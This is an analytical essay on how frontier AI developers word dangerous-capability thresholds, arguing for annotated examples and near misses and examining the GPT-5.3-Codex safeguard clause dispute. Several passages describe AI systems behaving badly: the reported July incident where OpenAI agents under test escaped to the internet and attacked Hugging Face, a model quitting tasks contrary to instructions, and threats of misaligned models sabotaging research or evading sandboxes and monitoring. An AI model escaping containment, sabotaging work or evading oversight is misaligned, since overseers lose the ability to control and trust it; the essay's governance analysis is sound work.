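# Criteria or Examples: How to Define Dangerous Capability Thresholds for Frontier AI

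## What are capability thresholds, and what would defining one by example mean?

A frontier safety framework is a policy, published by an AI developer, that sets out which model abilities call for which safeguards. "Frontier" refers to the most capable current general-purpose models. The frameworks address severe harms, such as help with biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, or AI research that runs faster than people can supervise it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first such framework in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish their own, and four more joined them later. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), nine of which contain capability thresholds. The frameworks began as voluntary, but California's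 Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish one that describes the thresholds they use.

A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a framework requires stronger safeguards or a halt. Most developers describe that level in general terms. They could also describe it with examples of models that would cross the threshold and models that would fall just short, explaining why in each case. Whether they should depends on what a threshold is for and what goes wrong when people try to apply one.

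### How a threshold triggers safeguards

The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the general form of a conditional commitment: if a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer delays release or further development if needed to put them in place. In the paper's worked example, X is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough that an attempt to make and release a weapon of mass destruction would have a substantial chance of success. Y requires the developer to offer the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to extract such advice. The developer must also store the model where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who has them can undo its training to refuse dangerous requests. A developer that cannot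 meet both requirements should not deploy or keep the model.

Part of the appeal is political, because people who expect dangerous models soon and people who doubt they will ever arrive can sign the same conditional promise. If the doubters are right, the promise requires little more than the testing.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry association of AI developers, describes several forms of this testing, including comparisons between a new model and an older one already judged safe, tests of whether a model removes a particular bottleneck such as a novice's lack of laboratory skill, and simulations in which people with and without the model carry out long stretches of an attack. Someone must then decide whether the results show that the model has crossed a threshold. A developer's recorded decision on that question is a determination,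 and the wording of the threshold matters most at this step.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches the High capability level until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. For a model that reaches the next level, Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that OpenAI would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required.

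Some frameworks tie safeguards to capability thresholds more loosely than others. Some developers fix in advance the safeguards that go with a capability, as the Frontier Model Forum notes, while others decide after reassessing the overall risk with safeguards in place. Anthropic loosened the tie in February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, describes how the company dropped its commitment to pause if it could not put the required mitigations in place, and turned some of the more demanding ones into recommendations for the whole industry. The table in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still lists mitigations for each threshold, but it separates those the company plans to carry out from those it says all developers should adopt, which Anthropic does not commit to carrying out on its own.

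One reason for that change was that Anthropic had an incentive, as Williams and Freund report, not to declare that it had crossed a higher threshold, because doing so would have meant very costly safeguards or even a pause. The same company usually writes the threshold, runs the tests, decides whether the threshold has been crossed and pays for the safeguards. If X is loosely worded, it is therefore interpreted by the party with the most to lose from a strict reading.

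### Why capability stands in for risk

A framework is meant to limit risk, meaning the likelihood of a harm together with its size. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) explains why developers mostly do not write their thresholds in those terms. Aviation regulators can cap the probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have the data and understand how aircraft fail. Nobody has comparable data for frontier AI, and it may fail in new ways.

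Compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model, has the opposite profile. It is easy to measure, and so far more of it has tended to mean more ability. But better algorithms can yield a dangerous model from less compute, and a very large model may have only harmless skills, so the Forum regards compute as a first filter at best. Capability lies between the two. A developer can test for it today, and it stands closer to the harm than compute does. (A further variant, which Meta uses, starts from a list of intolerable outcomes and examines whether a model would uniquely enable one of them.)

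A capability threshold by itself leaves out how people will use the model after release, which can change the danger a great deal. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) calls capability an "(imperfect) proxy for risk" and observes that capability evaluations still carry an implicit tolerance for risk. Much of that tolerance comes from imprecise adverbs. For example, a developer that promises safeguards once a model can "significantly" help a novice has accepted some lesser amount of help without stating how much.

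### One threshold, written two ways

A harmless invented case makes the alternatives easier to see. Suppose a cookery school lends its pupils an AI cooking assistant and wants a teacher in the room once the assistant is good enough to carry a beginner through an ambitious meal. The school might write:

> If the assistant can significantly help a beginner to cook a three-course dinner, a teacher must be present when pupils use it.

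The if-clause is a criterion, a general description that a model must satisfy to count as having crossed the threshold. The school then runs a trial in which 16 of 20 beginners who cook with the assistant serve all three courses, compared with 15 of 20 similar beginners who use a cookbook and a search engine. Two teachers disagree about whether the assistant has crossed the threshold, though both use the word "help" in an ordinary sense. One says it has, because the pupils relied on it at every step and succeeded in serving dinner. The other says it made almost no difference.

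The school could keep its sentence and add three things to it:

> *Positive example.* Of 20 beginners who cook with the assistant, 16 serve all three courses. Of 20 similar beginners with a cookbook and a search engine, 4 do. The assistant crosses the threshold. *Near miss.* In a second trial with the same design, 16 beginners succeed with the assistant and 15 succeed with a cookbook and a search engine. The assistant does not cross the threshold. *Annotation.* The gap between the two groups decides both cases. The assisted group's success alone is not enough, and the menu is irrelevant.

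A positive example is a described case that the drafters say crosses the threshold. A near miss is a case that falls short because of one identifiable feature, here the result in the comparison group. Everything else stays the same, so a reader can trace the different answer to that feature. The annotation is the stated reason an example does or doesn't cross the threshold, including which facts decided it. Without it, a teacher might draw a different lesson from the pair, for instance that every assistant needs a trial with forty people.

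These additions settle the teachers' disagreement. The relevant measure is uplift, the usual term in AI safety for how much more a person can do with a model than with the other means available.

The longer rule is a mixture because it still begins with the criterion. Most rules will probably be mixtures, since a list of examples with no general description would leave readers guessing at its subject, and a drafter can add an example to any criterion without changing how the rule works. The two methods differ in whether the criterion or the examples govern when they conflict.

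Suppose the school buys a new version of the assistant, which operates a robot arm and cooks the whole dinner while the beginner looks on. Almost every beginner who has one serves three courses, and few of the others do. If the criterion governs, a teacher could fairly decide that this is not *helping a beginner to cook*, because the beginner cooks nothing. If the examples govern, the teacher compares the new case with the two old ones on the feature identified in the annotation. The gap between the groups is large, as in the positive example, so the assistant crosses the threshold. The same page supports both determinations unless the school adds a status clause, which states whether the examples are binding and whether the criterion or an example prevails when they conflict. Drafters of statutes that contain examples face the same choice.

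### Three sources of doubt

People may disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold because they interpret the threshold's wording differently or because they disagree about the evidence. Examples can resolve only some of these disagreements.

A text is ambiguous when it has two or more distinct readings that give different answers. The teachers' rule was ambiguous because "significantly help" could refer to the total amount of help or to the help added beyond a cookbook. A term is vague when it has borderline cases even though everyone agrees on its meaning. If both teachers accept that the gap between the groups is what counts, and a trial comes out at 16 against 10, they may still hesitate over whether that gap is significant, and a dictionary will not help them. Evidential uncertainty arises when the meaning is clear but the tests do not show whether the model meets the threshold.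 For example, the school might have run no trial and know only that the assistant scored full marks in a written quiz on sauces.

One way to tell these disagreements apart is to imagine that the parties know every relevant fact. If they would then agree, the disagreement was about evidence. Otherwise it comes from the wording, and either the parties interpret the words differently or they interpret them the same way and the case is borderline.

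The Carnegie Endowment paper contains a good specimen of a question whose meaning is mostly clear and whose answer is out of reach. The ideal test of its weapons threshold would give determined people without expertise some basic equipment and the model, tell them to produce and release a particular weapon, and compare their success with that of a group without the model. Nobody could run such a test, most obviously because a success would be a catastrophe. Evaluators fall back on approximations, such as laboratory work with a harmless organism or, far more often, sets of questions about biology and chemistry. (Even the ideal test has a vague spot, since participants would have to succeed "a reasonably high percentage of the time".)

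Developers do not always keep these doubts apart. Anthropic (2026), explaining its new policy, wrote that preset capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Yet most of what the company went on to describe is a shortage of evidence, which better wording would not have fixed. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high either. It also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still unclear, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended. Some of the doubt may still have been about wording, because people can disagree over whether a middling result meets the word "significantly" however good the study is.

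The Astra case looks like a purer example of evidential uncertainty. In early August, OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that by 1 September the company had concluded that the model met the threshold, and attributes the change to further evidence and additional evaluations.

In principle, examples help more with ambiguity than with vagueness. A single well-chosen near miss can rule out a reading entirely, as it did for the cookery school. The school's two cases also establish that a gap of 12 beginners is enough and a gap of 1 is too little, but a gap of 6 is as doubtful as before. More examples would narrow the doubtful range without eliminating it.

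An example can do almost nothing to reduce evidential uncertainty, because describing a trial does not supply its result. It helps a little if drafters describe their cases in terms of test results, because this also settles what sort of evidence will count, so evaluators don't have to argue about it. The risk is that the threshold comes to track the test instead of the danger. Developers more often handle missing evidence with a buffer, applying the safeguards when tests suggest that a model is near the threshold, without waiting for proof that it has crossed it.

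### What a good definition has to achieve

Raman and colleagues say thresholds should be specific enough that several evaluators "with access to the same resources" would agree on whether a given model has crossed them. They state this for risk thresholds and credit it to a 2023 publication of the British government's technology department, but it also applies to capability thresholds. A slightly narrower standard, that several evaluators with the same *evidence* should reach the same answer, is more useful for judging a threshold's wording. Two teams with equal budgets and equal access to a model may get different findings because they ran different tests, which would not be a fault in the wording. If they have identical findings and still disagree about whether the model has crossed the threshold, the wording is a likely cause.

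Current practice is not guaranteed to meet this standard. Anthropic chose to leave evaluators flexibility in how they apply its thresholds, and it acknowledges that, as a result, one party's idea of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's".

Agreement among evaluators is also not enough. They would all agree on whether the cooking assistant scored above 90 on the sauce quiz, but the score would reveal little about how well it helps people cook dinner. Criteria and examples should therefore be tested for ambiguity, gaming and drift. A definition is ambiguous if it can be read in two ways that would lead evaluators with the same evidence to different determinations. It can be gamed if a developer can meet its letter, or stay just outside it, while defeating its purpose, for instance by tuning an assistant to fall one beginner short of the published example. It drifts if the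 line moves from where the drafters put it, as it would if the school reprinted its rule unchanged but let the comparison group use last year's assistant instead of the cookbook.

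## How do AI developers word their thresholds now?

The cookery school's rule depended on a single adverb. AI developers' published thresholds contain many such words, along with baselines, hypothetical attackers, a few numbers and some scattered examples.

AI developers often change the wording of their thresholds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed that version as current on 2 December. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, reached version 3.1 in April. OpenAI's thresholds come from version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework*, dated April 2025, and may soon change. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the document because it no longer fits the systems OpenAI is building.

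### Degree words

Anthropic's first threshold covers known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses it if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make or obtain, and use, a weapon of this kind that has "serious potential for catastrophic damages". OpenAI's High level for the same danger requires "meaningful counterfactual assistance" (also called uplift) to novices who want to create known threats. Both companies describe the people and the weapon in some detail, but neither specifies how much help is enough to cross the threshold. The Frontier Model Forum compared developers' biosafety thresholds and found that all of them rely on words like "significant" and leave the developer to judge what counts.

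Degree words also describe things other than how much a model helps. OpenAI's High level for cybersecurity covers a model that automates whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and use of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities". If a model broke into a test network that had every security update except last month's, two evaluators could agree on everything the model did and still disagree about whether the network was reasonably hardened. OpenAI's Critical level has the same problem with "many" and "hardened".

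Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems, meaning systems that pursue goals their developer did not intend, uses several words of degree. It covers AI systems that are "highly relied on", have "extensive access to sensitive assets" and have "moderate capacity" for autonomous operation and subterfuge, to the point where they could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. Doubt about any one of these conditions can make it unclear whether a system meets the threshold. Anthropic heads the column "Capability or usage threshold", and this one depends partly on use, so an unchanged model could meet the threshold because a company gave it more access.

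Officials at each company decide how these words apply in a given case. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application" and, together with the chief executive, makes the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, reviews the test results and can determine that a model has crossed a threshold. Its determinations also reflect "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", and it sends its recommendations to the company's leadership, which makes the final decision. Neither company has published a general account of how much help its decision-makers would regard as significant or meaningful.

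### Baselines and comparison groups

Unlike the cookery school's first rule, OpenAI's biological threshold specifies a baseline. It compares the model's assistance with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, so only added help counts.

Anthropic's first threshold has no such comparison, so it is open to both of the teachers' readings. The safeguards recommended in the same row suggest that only added help counts, because they require a developer to argue that users will not become "significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm". This wording implies a comparison, but the row does not specify the baseline, which could be a person with no AI or a person with last year's model.

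The company's second threshold, for novel weapons, is more explicit. A model crosses it if it can substitute for scarce human expertise, so that a well-resourced team could use it to do what would otherwise require one of the world's few leading specialists. A footnote explains that "otherwise" means, for example, in a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023.

The baseline year affects what counts towards crossing a threshold. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so the help a person could get from it is part of the background under a 2023 baseline but counts towards crossing under a 2021 baseline. The two thresholds concern different weapons and different users, so they shouldn't be expected to give the same answer. But a reader couldn't tell from the words "significantly" and "meaningful" alone that the companies use different baseline years.

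Some thresholds compare models with people. OpenAI's High level for AI self-improvement takes the company's researchers as they worked in 2024, and requires a model to help them as much as if each had gained a "highly performant mid-career research engineer" as an assistant. This is easier to picture than "significant acceleration" because managers know roughly what a mid-career engineer contributes. But "highly performant" is also a matter of degree, so an evaluator has to decide how good such an engineer is before measuring a model against one.

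### Scenarios

A developer can also describe an event and set the threshold at the ability to cause it. Google builds its whole scheme this way. It identifies the main foreseeable paths by which a model could lead to severe harm, then defines each Critical Capability Level as "the minimal set of capabilities" a model would need to do so. The April version added lower Tracked Capability Levels for risks that are significant but less than severe. This method ties each threshold closely to a harm, which is an advantage over using a test score alone. But the thresholds are only as complete as the list of paths, so a model that opened up an unforeseen path could fall outside all of them.

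One half of OpenAI's Critical level for biology is a scenario with hardly any degree words. A model crosses the threshold if, once connected to tools and equipment, it can complete the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a regulated or novel biological threat "without human intervention". This is clearer than "meaningful assistance", because a person either intervened or didn't. But evaluators would still need to know whether a technician who refills an empty machine has intervened, which a single near-miss example could settle.

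Meta went furthest in this direction. Its *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) lists threat scenarios for each outcome Meta wants to prevent, and reserves its highest level for a model that would "uniquely enable" one of those scenarios. A model that gives significant uplift towards a scenario without enabling it falls one level lower. The top level therefore avoids the question of how much help is "significant", but it depends on what else is available. If a second developer's model, or patient work with ordinary tools, could also make the scenario possible, a developer can argue that its own model does not enable it uniquely.

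### Numbers

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, has used numbers more directly than the others. Under its *Risk Management Framework* (2025), its criterion for releasing a system was an answer rate below 1 in 20 on restricted queries about subjects such as biological weapons. Given the same queries and the same grading, any two evaluators should reach the same result. The number measures how often a model answers, however, and a developer can lower that by training the model to refuse. A highly capable model that nearly always refuses would pass, with its ability intact for anyone who gets round the refusals. In the terms used here it is a threshold for safeguards, with a capability threshold missing behind it.

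In the other frameworks, the numbers are part of longer definitions. OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement is met if a model brings about a generational improvement in one-fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, "sustainably for several months". The framework gives four weeks as an example, which implies about twenty weeks in 2024. The fraction is exact, but "generational" and "several" are not. OpenAI calls this test a lagging indicator, and by the time anyone can apply it, the acceleration has been under way for months. The alternative test, which OpenAI calls the leading indicator, is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". It could give warning, but it has no number, so applying it depends on judgement.

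Anthropic's threshold for automated research can also be met in either of two ways. A company's models cross it if they could fully substitute for all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. They also cross it if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably relate to automated research. Anthropic tests for this acceleration by a doubling of the rate of progress, and gives a worked calculation in a footnote. This is the most heavily specified threshold in the document, but applying it still requires judgment, because it must be "plausible" that the doubling is "substantially attributable" to automation, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

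OpenAI and Google also use numbers that are not part of their definitions. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds", which are scores on automated tests chosen in advance as signs that a model may have reached a level. Google's "alert thresholds" have a similar purpose but may draw on expert assessments as well as scores. When a model reaches one, Google examines it more closely. If Google then concludes that the model is still far from the Critical Capability Level and its risks are acceptable, the response may include updating the alert threshold. At both companies, the scores help determine when people examine a model more closely, but people reach their conclusions using the general wording of the definitions.

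Two OpenAI documents use nearly the same threshold wording for very different amounts of harm. OpenAI wrote the *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal duties in California and the European Union, and says that it applies the *Preparedness Framework* as a foundation. The *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The *Frontier Governance Framework* defines systemic risk to include incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. Yet its middle tier for biological and chemical weapons repeats the *Preparedness Framework*'s High threshold almost word for word, including the 2021 baseline. The harm is smaller by a factor of twenty or more, but both thresholds require "meaningful counterfactual assistance". Either that phrase is loose enough to cover both levels of harm, or one of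 the documents sets its threshold in the wrong place.

### Fragments of examples

Anthropic and OpenAI both make their thresholds less abstract by attaching short examples to particular words, often in a footnote or after "e.g.".

| Developer | Words in the threshold | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "basic technical backgrounds" | Undergraduate degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM) |
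| Anthropic | "well-resourced team" | Millions of dollars, and support from recent PhDs from top international programmes |
| Anthropic | "small number" of leading specialists | Hundreds |
| Anthropic | "catastrophic harm" from novel weapons | Consequences comparable to those of COVID-19, or worse |
| OpenAI | "highly dangerous novel threat vector" | A new agent comparable to those in the US health authorities' most dangerous class |
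| OpenAI | "generational model improvement" | The step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3 |

Without the footnote, readers might take "well-resourced" to mean a national weapons laboratory with a budget in the billions, and a model would have to be far more capable to make a difference to a team like that. They might also wrongly take "small number" to mean five or six people.

None of these illustrations is a full case with a verdict; each explains only one term. Together, Anthropic's describe a team with a few million dollars and some recent PhDs that wants to make something as destructive as COVID-19 and, in 2023, would have had to recruit one of a few hundred specialists. But the footnotes don't describe what a model did in a test, how the team fared with and without it, or whether the result was enough to meet the threshold. The illustrations specify the attacker and the severity of the harm,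 but not how much help from a model would count.

OpenAI's legal document comes closer in form, since each tier in its cyber, weapons and loss-of-control tables has a column headed "Examples". The entries are short lists of abilities. For biological and chemical weapons, the lowest tier includes a model that "troubleshoots common failure modes without prompting", and the middle tier includes one whose information "enables accurate and successful troubleshooting". A model that accurately troubleshoots common failures fits both. The tiers presumably differ in how hard a non-specialist would find it to get the same information elsewhere, which the middle tier's description already covers with its 2021 baseline. In the cyber table, the lowest tier's examples include "generic attack methodology questions", which are things a user might type rather than abilities of a model. No entry describes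 a particular model, gives a reason or identifies a near miss.

The tables also have no status clause to settle which tier applies when a model matches the examples of one tier and the description of another. OpenAI has written such a clause for the illustrative safeguards in an appendix to the *Preparedness Framework*, cautioning that they "should not be construed as a definitive checklist".

The closest thing to an annotated example in any of these documents is in the changelog at the back of Anthropic's policy. The entry concerns a case raised in discussion of the automated-research threshold, in which overall AI progress is steady or slowing but the company estimates that it is dramatically faster than it would be without advanced AI tools. Anthropic says this would not cross the threshold, because there could be a strong argument for expecting the trend to continue and not accelerate,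 and the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement. This annotated near miss takes only a few lines, reveals nothing dangerous, and resolves a question that had troubled careful readers of the criterion. However, an evaluator who consults only the threshold table will not see it.

### Examples in rules for model behaviour

The same companies use examples freely when they write rules for what a model may say. OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which sets out how its models should behave, is full of sample requests with better and worse replies. In a pair of examples from its first public version, of May 2024, the model should decline to give a user tips for getting away with stealing small things, but should tell a shopkeeper which common shoplifting methods to watch out for. The information overlaps heavily, so a reader can see that the user's stated purpose decides whether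 the model should help. OpenAI added a comment that the shopkeeper might be lying, and that the model should answer anyway. It is hard to show in a general rule that OpenAI had noticed this risk and accepted it.

Anthropic does something similar with its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that screen what users send to a model and what it sends back. The company writes a list of permitted and forbidden classes of content, has a model generate many sample exchanges for each class, and trains the filters on those. When it introduced the method in 2025, it gave the example that recipes for mustard are allowed and recipes for mustard gas are not. Its current scaling policy commits it to safeguards at least as robust as the first of these filters. The safeguard for Anthropic's first weapons threshold is therefore based on contrasting examples, although the threshold itself depends on the word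 "significantly".

Developers have good reasons for some of this difference. A rule about replies applies to an enormous number of ordinary conversations, so its drafters have plenty of real cases to use as examples, and a model can learn from those examples directly. A capability threshold applies to a handful of determinations a year, each about a model that did not exist when the drafters wrote the text. A mistaken refusal also does the company very little harm, whereas an example of what meets a capability threshold could delay a release if the company's next model matched it.

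### Why developers keep the wording general

Anthropic says it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" about which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, mainly because AI is developing too quickly. In October 2024, it stopped relying on tests fixed in advance because they might miss emerging risks or be stricter than the danger warranted, and because its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand.

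Anthropic also concluded from its first year under the policy that it needed more flexibility. Its review found several small departures from the policy's exact terms. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and the extra days had improved them. It had also replaced some placeholder tasks with better ones, although an ambiguous passage could be read as requiring it to amend the policy as well. But its remedy for both lapses included clearer wording, so the episode is weaker evidence for general language than the company's conclusion suggests.

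Google says its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis" because the science of AI risk assessment is still developing. OpenAI regards any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities. It also wants room to discount results from poorly designed evaluations. In its legal document, OpenAI adds that some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that passing them does not by itself mean the model has reached it.

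OpenAI may also come to rely less on thresholds for some purposes. Its September 2026 paper, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, proposes that developers produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by rewarding good results. The training run itself would trigger this duty, whatever capabilities the model had shown. Anthropic's policy keeps the thresholds and recommends that a developer that crosses one make "a strong argument" that the risk is under control, where "strong" is another degree word, this time applied to safeguards.

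Almost all the companies' reasons are against fixing a *test* in advance, and they are weaker reasons against describing what crossing a threshold would look like. Anthropic's ruling on steady progress does not commit the company to any particular evaluation, and better measurement will not make the ruling obsolete. An example based on trial results could become outdated more easily, since a new kind of trial could make it awkward to apply, but evaluators could still learn from it how large a difference the drafters had in mind.

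Secrecy might be a better objection, because a realistic positive example for a weapons threshold might contain information that people could exploit to cause harm. Anthropic reserves the right to remove such information from its public risk reports. The drafters could avoid much of the problem by reporting how the assisted and unassisted groups performed and leaving out the biology. Anthropic hopes that its recommendations, which are now general, will become "increasingly specific over time".

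## Where has the wording left a real case undecided?

OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. Within days the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released it without safeguards required by the company's own *Preparedness Framework*. The dispute was about how to interpret one line of the framework, and OpenAI conceded that the wording was ambiguous. Anthropic has also struggled to decide whether its models had crossed particular thresholds, but only partly because of the wording.

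### The GPT-5.3-Codex clause

In OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model, the company treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time. Its framework attaches four requirements to that level. Nobody disputed the ones about security, misuse and support for cyber defence. The remaining one reads:

> "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment … for large-scale internal deployment"

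These safeguards are meant to stop a misaligned model from deceiving staff or sabotaging research while the company uses it in-house.

The neighbouring column of the same table describes the harms that OpenAI had in mind. One is a flood of automated cyberattacks. Another is a model that gets past the company's own sandboxes and monitoring, which could leave OpenAI unable to manage any other risk. The sentence about this second harm begins "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, enough to complete something like a cyberattack, without a person directing it. The requirement itself does not mention autonomy, so there are two ways to read it:

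- **Cyber-only reading:** if a model is High in cybersecurity (C) and the company deploys it internally at large scale (D), the misalignment safeguards apply (M). In symbols, C ∧ D → M.
- **Cyber-plus-autonomy reading:** the safeguards apply only if the model also has long-range autonomy (A). In symbols, C ∧ D ∧ A → M.

The readings give different answers only when C and D are true and A is false. OpenAI held that GPT-5.3-Codex was such a case. In a note in the system card, the company wrote that it had "recently realized" its wording could give the impression that High cyber capability was enough. It said it had always meant the cyber-plus-autonomy reading and would make this more explicit in later versions. The Midas Project took the cyber-only reading, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026, Fortune).

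The grammar favors the cyber-only reading. The requirement already contains one condition, large-scale internal deployment, and the drafters could have added autonomy as a second in a few words. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, a review of the model on the forum LessWrong, also calls the passage unambiguous.

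The table's layout lends some support to OpenAI's reading. The column of requirements is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", and the only risk in that row that involves a misaligned model depends on autonomy. It would be a little odd to require protection against that risk when a model lacks the autonomy the table says is needed.

A reader with no stake in this model had noticed the problem ten months earlier. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the then-new document, lists misalignment safeguards among the consequences of High cyber capability, but adds "probably" and explains in a footnote that they might apply only with long-range autonomy. This is better evidence of real ambiguity than OpenAI's own note, because the company had an interest in finding the text unclear once it had released the model. The commentary also weakens OpenAI's excuse, because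 it made the doubt public long before the release. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have settled any unclear wording first and released the model afterwards.

According to the same commentary, the framework lets a developer argue that a model is safe from misalignment because it lacks autonomous capability. This brings the two readings closer together, because autonomy still matters on the cyber-only reading, where a lack of it can serve as a defence. On that reading, OpenAI would have had to make a documented case that GPT-5.3-Codex could not act alone for long. On OpenAI's own reading, it did not have to make that case until someone established that the model could. OpenAI did monitor its staff's use of the model, but only after the fact, and it acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a formal report on internal deployment risks.

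One example would have settled what the clause means. The drafters could have described a model that is High in cybersecurity, is used across the whole company, and stops for instructions every hour, and then written either "safeguards required" or "safeguards not required, because the model lacks long-range autonomy". A clearer criterion would have worked just as well, and adding "and has long-range autonomy" would have been shorter. But writing an example would have forced the drafters to notice the case, because someone who has to decide whether such a model needs safeguards quickly finds out that colleagues disagree.

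### The missing test for autonomy

Even with the clause settled in OpenAI's favour, the company still had to decide whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. It had no robust evaluation for this and no threshold score, so it relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a test of command-line tasks. A spokesperson told Fortune that the model "did not demonstrate" the capability on these tests, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the judgement.

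The system card contains evidence on both sides. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model keep finding new results after tens of hours of analysis. But Irregular, a security company that tested the model, reported that when the model abandoned a challenge, it had often asked for hints or given up, contrary to instructions. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. None of this shows whether the model could complete a whole cyberattack alone, as the definition requires.

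OpenAI also used different standards of proof for the two conditions. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule this out, but treated it as lacking autonomy because it had no evidence of autonomy. The LessWrong review objects that a developer that cannot rule out autonomy should treat the model as having it. If OpenAI had done so, the answer would have been the same whether the wording required cyber capability alone or autonomy as well.

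In OpenAI's defence, a capability with no agreed test is very hard to rule out, so the review's rule could put nearly every strong model under the safeguards until someone built a test. But OpenAI had identified long-range autonomy as a research priority ten months before the release, so it was partly responsible for the lack of a test. An example of a model with long-range autonomy would have shown evaluators what to look for, but not whether GPT-5.3-Codex would behave that way.

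### What the law has decided

Before California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, ambiguity in a voluntary framework would have been a matter of reputation. The law requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish and forbids misleading statements about doing so. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes it as taking "a very light-touch approach" centred on transparency. Each company drafts its own framework, and that wording then determines whether the company has broken the law. Penalties could run into millions of dollars. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied.

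Nolan reported that the Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. No official ruling on the allegation appears to have followed. In November the Attorney General sued OpenAI over a different event. In July, OpenAI agents under test had reached the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* invokes the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws and alleges, among other things, that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the suit also accuses the company of obstructing the state's investigations. A court could decide these claims without interpreting the February clause.

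The July attack changed the argument about autonomy. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has …*, that the models involved clearly had long-range autonomy, since they had operated by themselves for days. If Johnston is right, A is true and OpenAI's reading no longer excuses it from the safeguards. (Someone could still ask whether a test with hundreds of agents is a "large-scale internal deployment".)

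The same attack exposed another ambiguous phrase. One route to OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity requires a model to develop working exploits for previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many hardened systems. Johnston thought that the models met this requirement on a plain reading, but acknowledged that the phrase was open to dispute. It could mean that a model must produce at least one exploit at every severity level, perhaps including one that gives control of an operating system at its deepest level, or it could mean that exploits of any severity count. A near-miss example would resolve the ambiguity by describing a model that breaks into many hardened systems through moderate flaws but never gains the deepest level of control, and stating whether it meets the threshold and why.

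A model can also reach Critical by carrying out novel attack strategies against hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. This second route does not use the phrase "all severity levels", so clarifying that phrase would not have settled whether the July models were Critical. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions on that point. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published on 18 August, lists the Hugging Face incident and the evidence that the company's model Astra might be Critical as separate developments.

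### When a developer cannot rule a threshold out

Anthropic made a "cannot rule it out" decision nine months before OpenAI did. In May 2025, it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), stricter protections that its policy then tied to the threshold for helping people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain weapons of mass destruction. The protections made the model's weights harder to steal and blocked a narrow range of weapons-related answers. Anthropic called the step precautionary and provisional. It had clearly ruled out that any earlier model had crossed the threshold. It concluded that it could no longer do so for Opus 4, though it had not determined that Opus 4 had crossed it.

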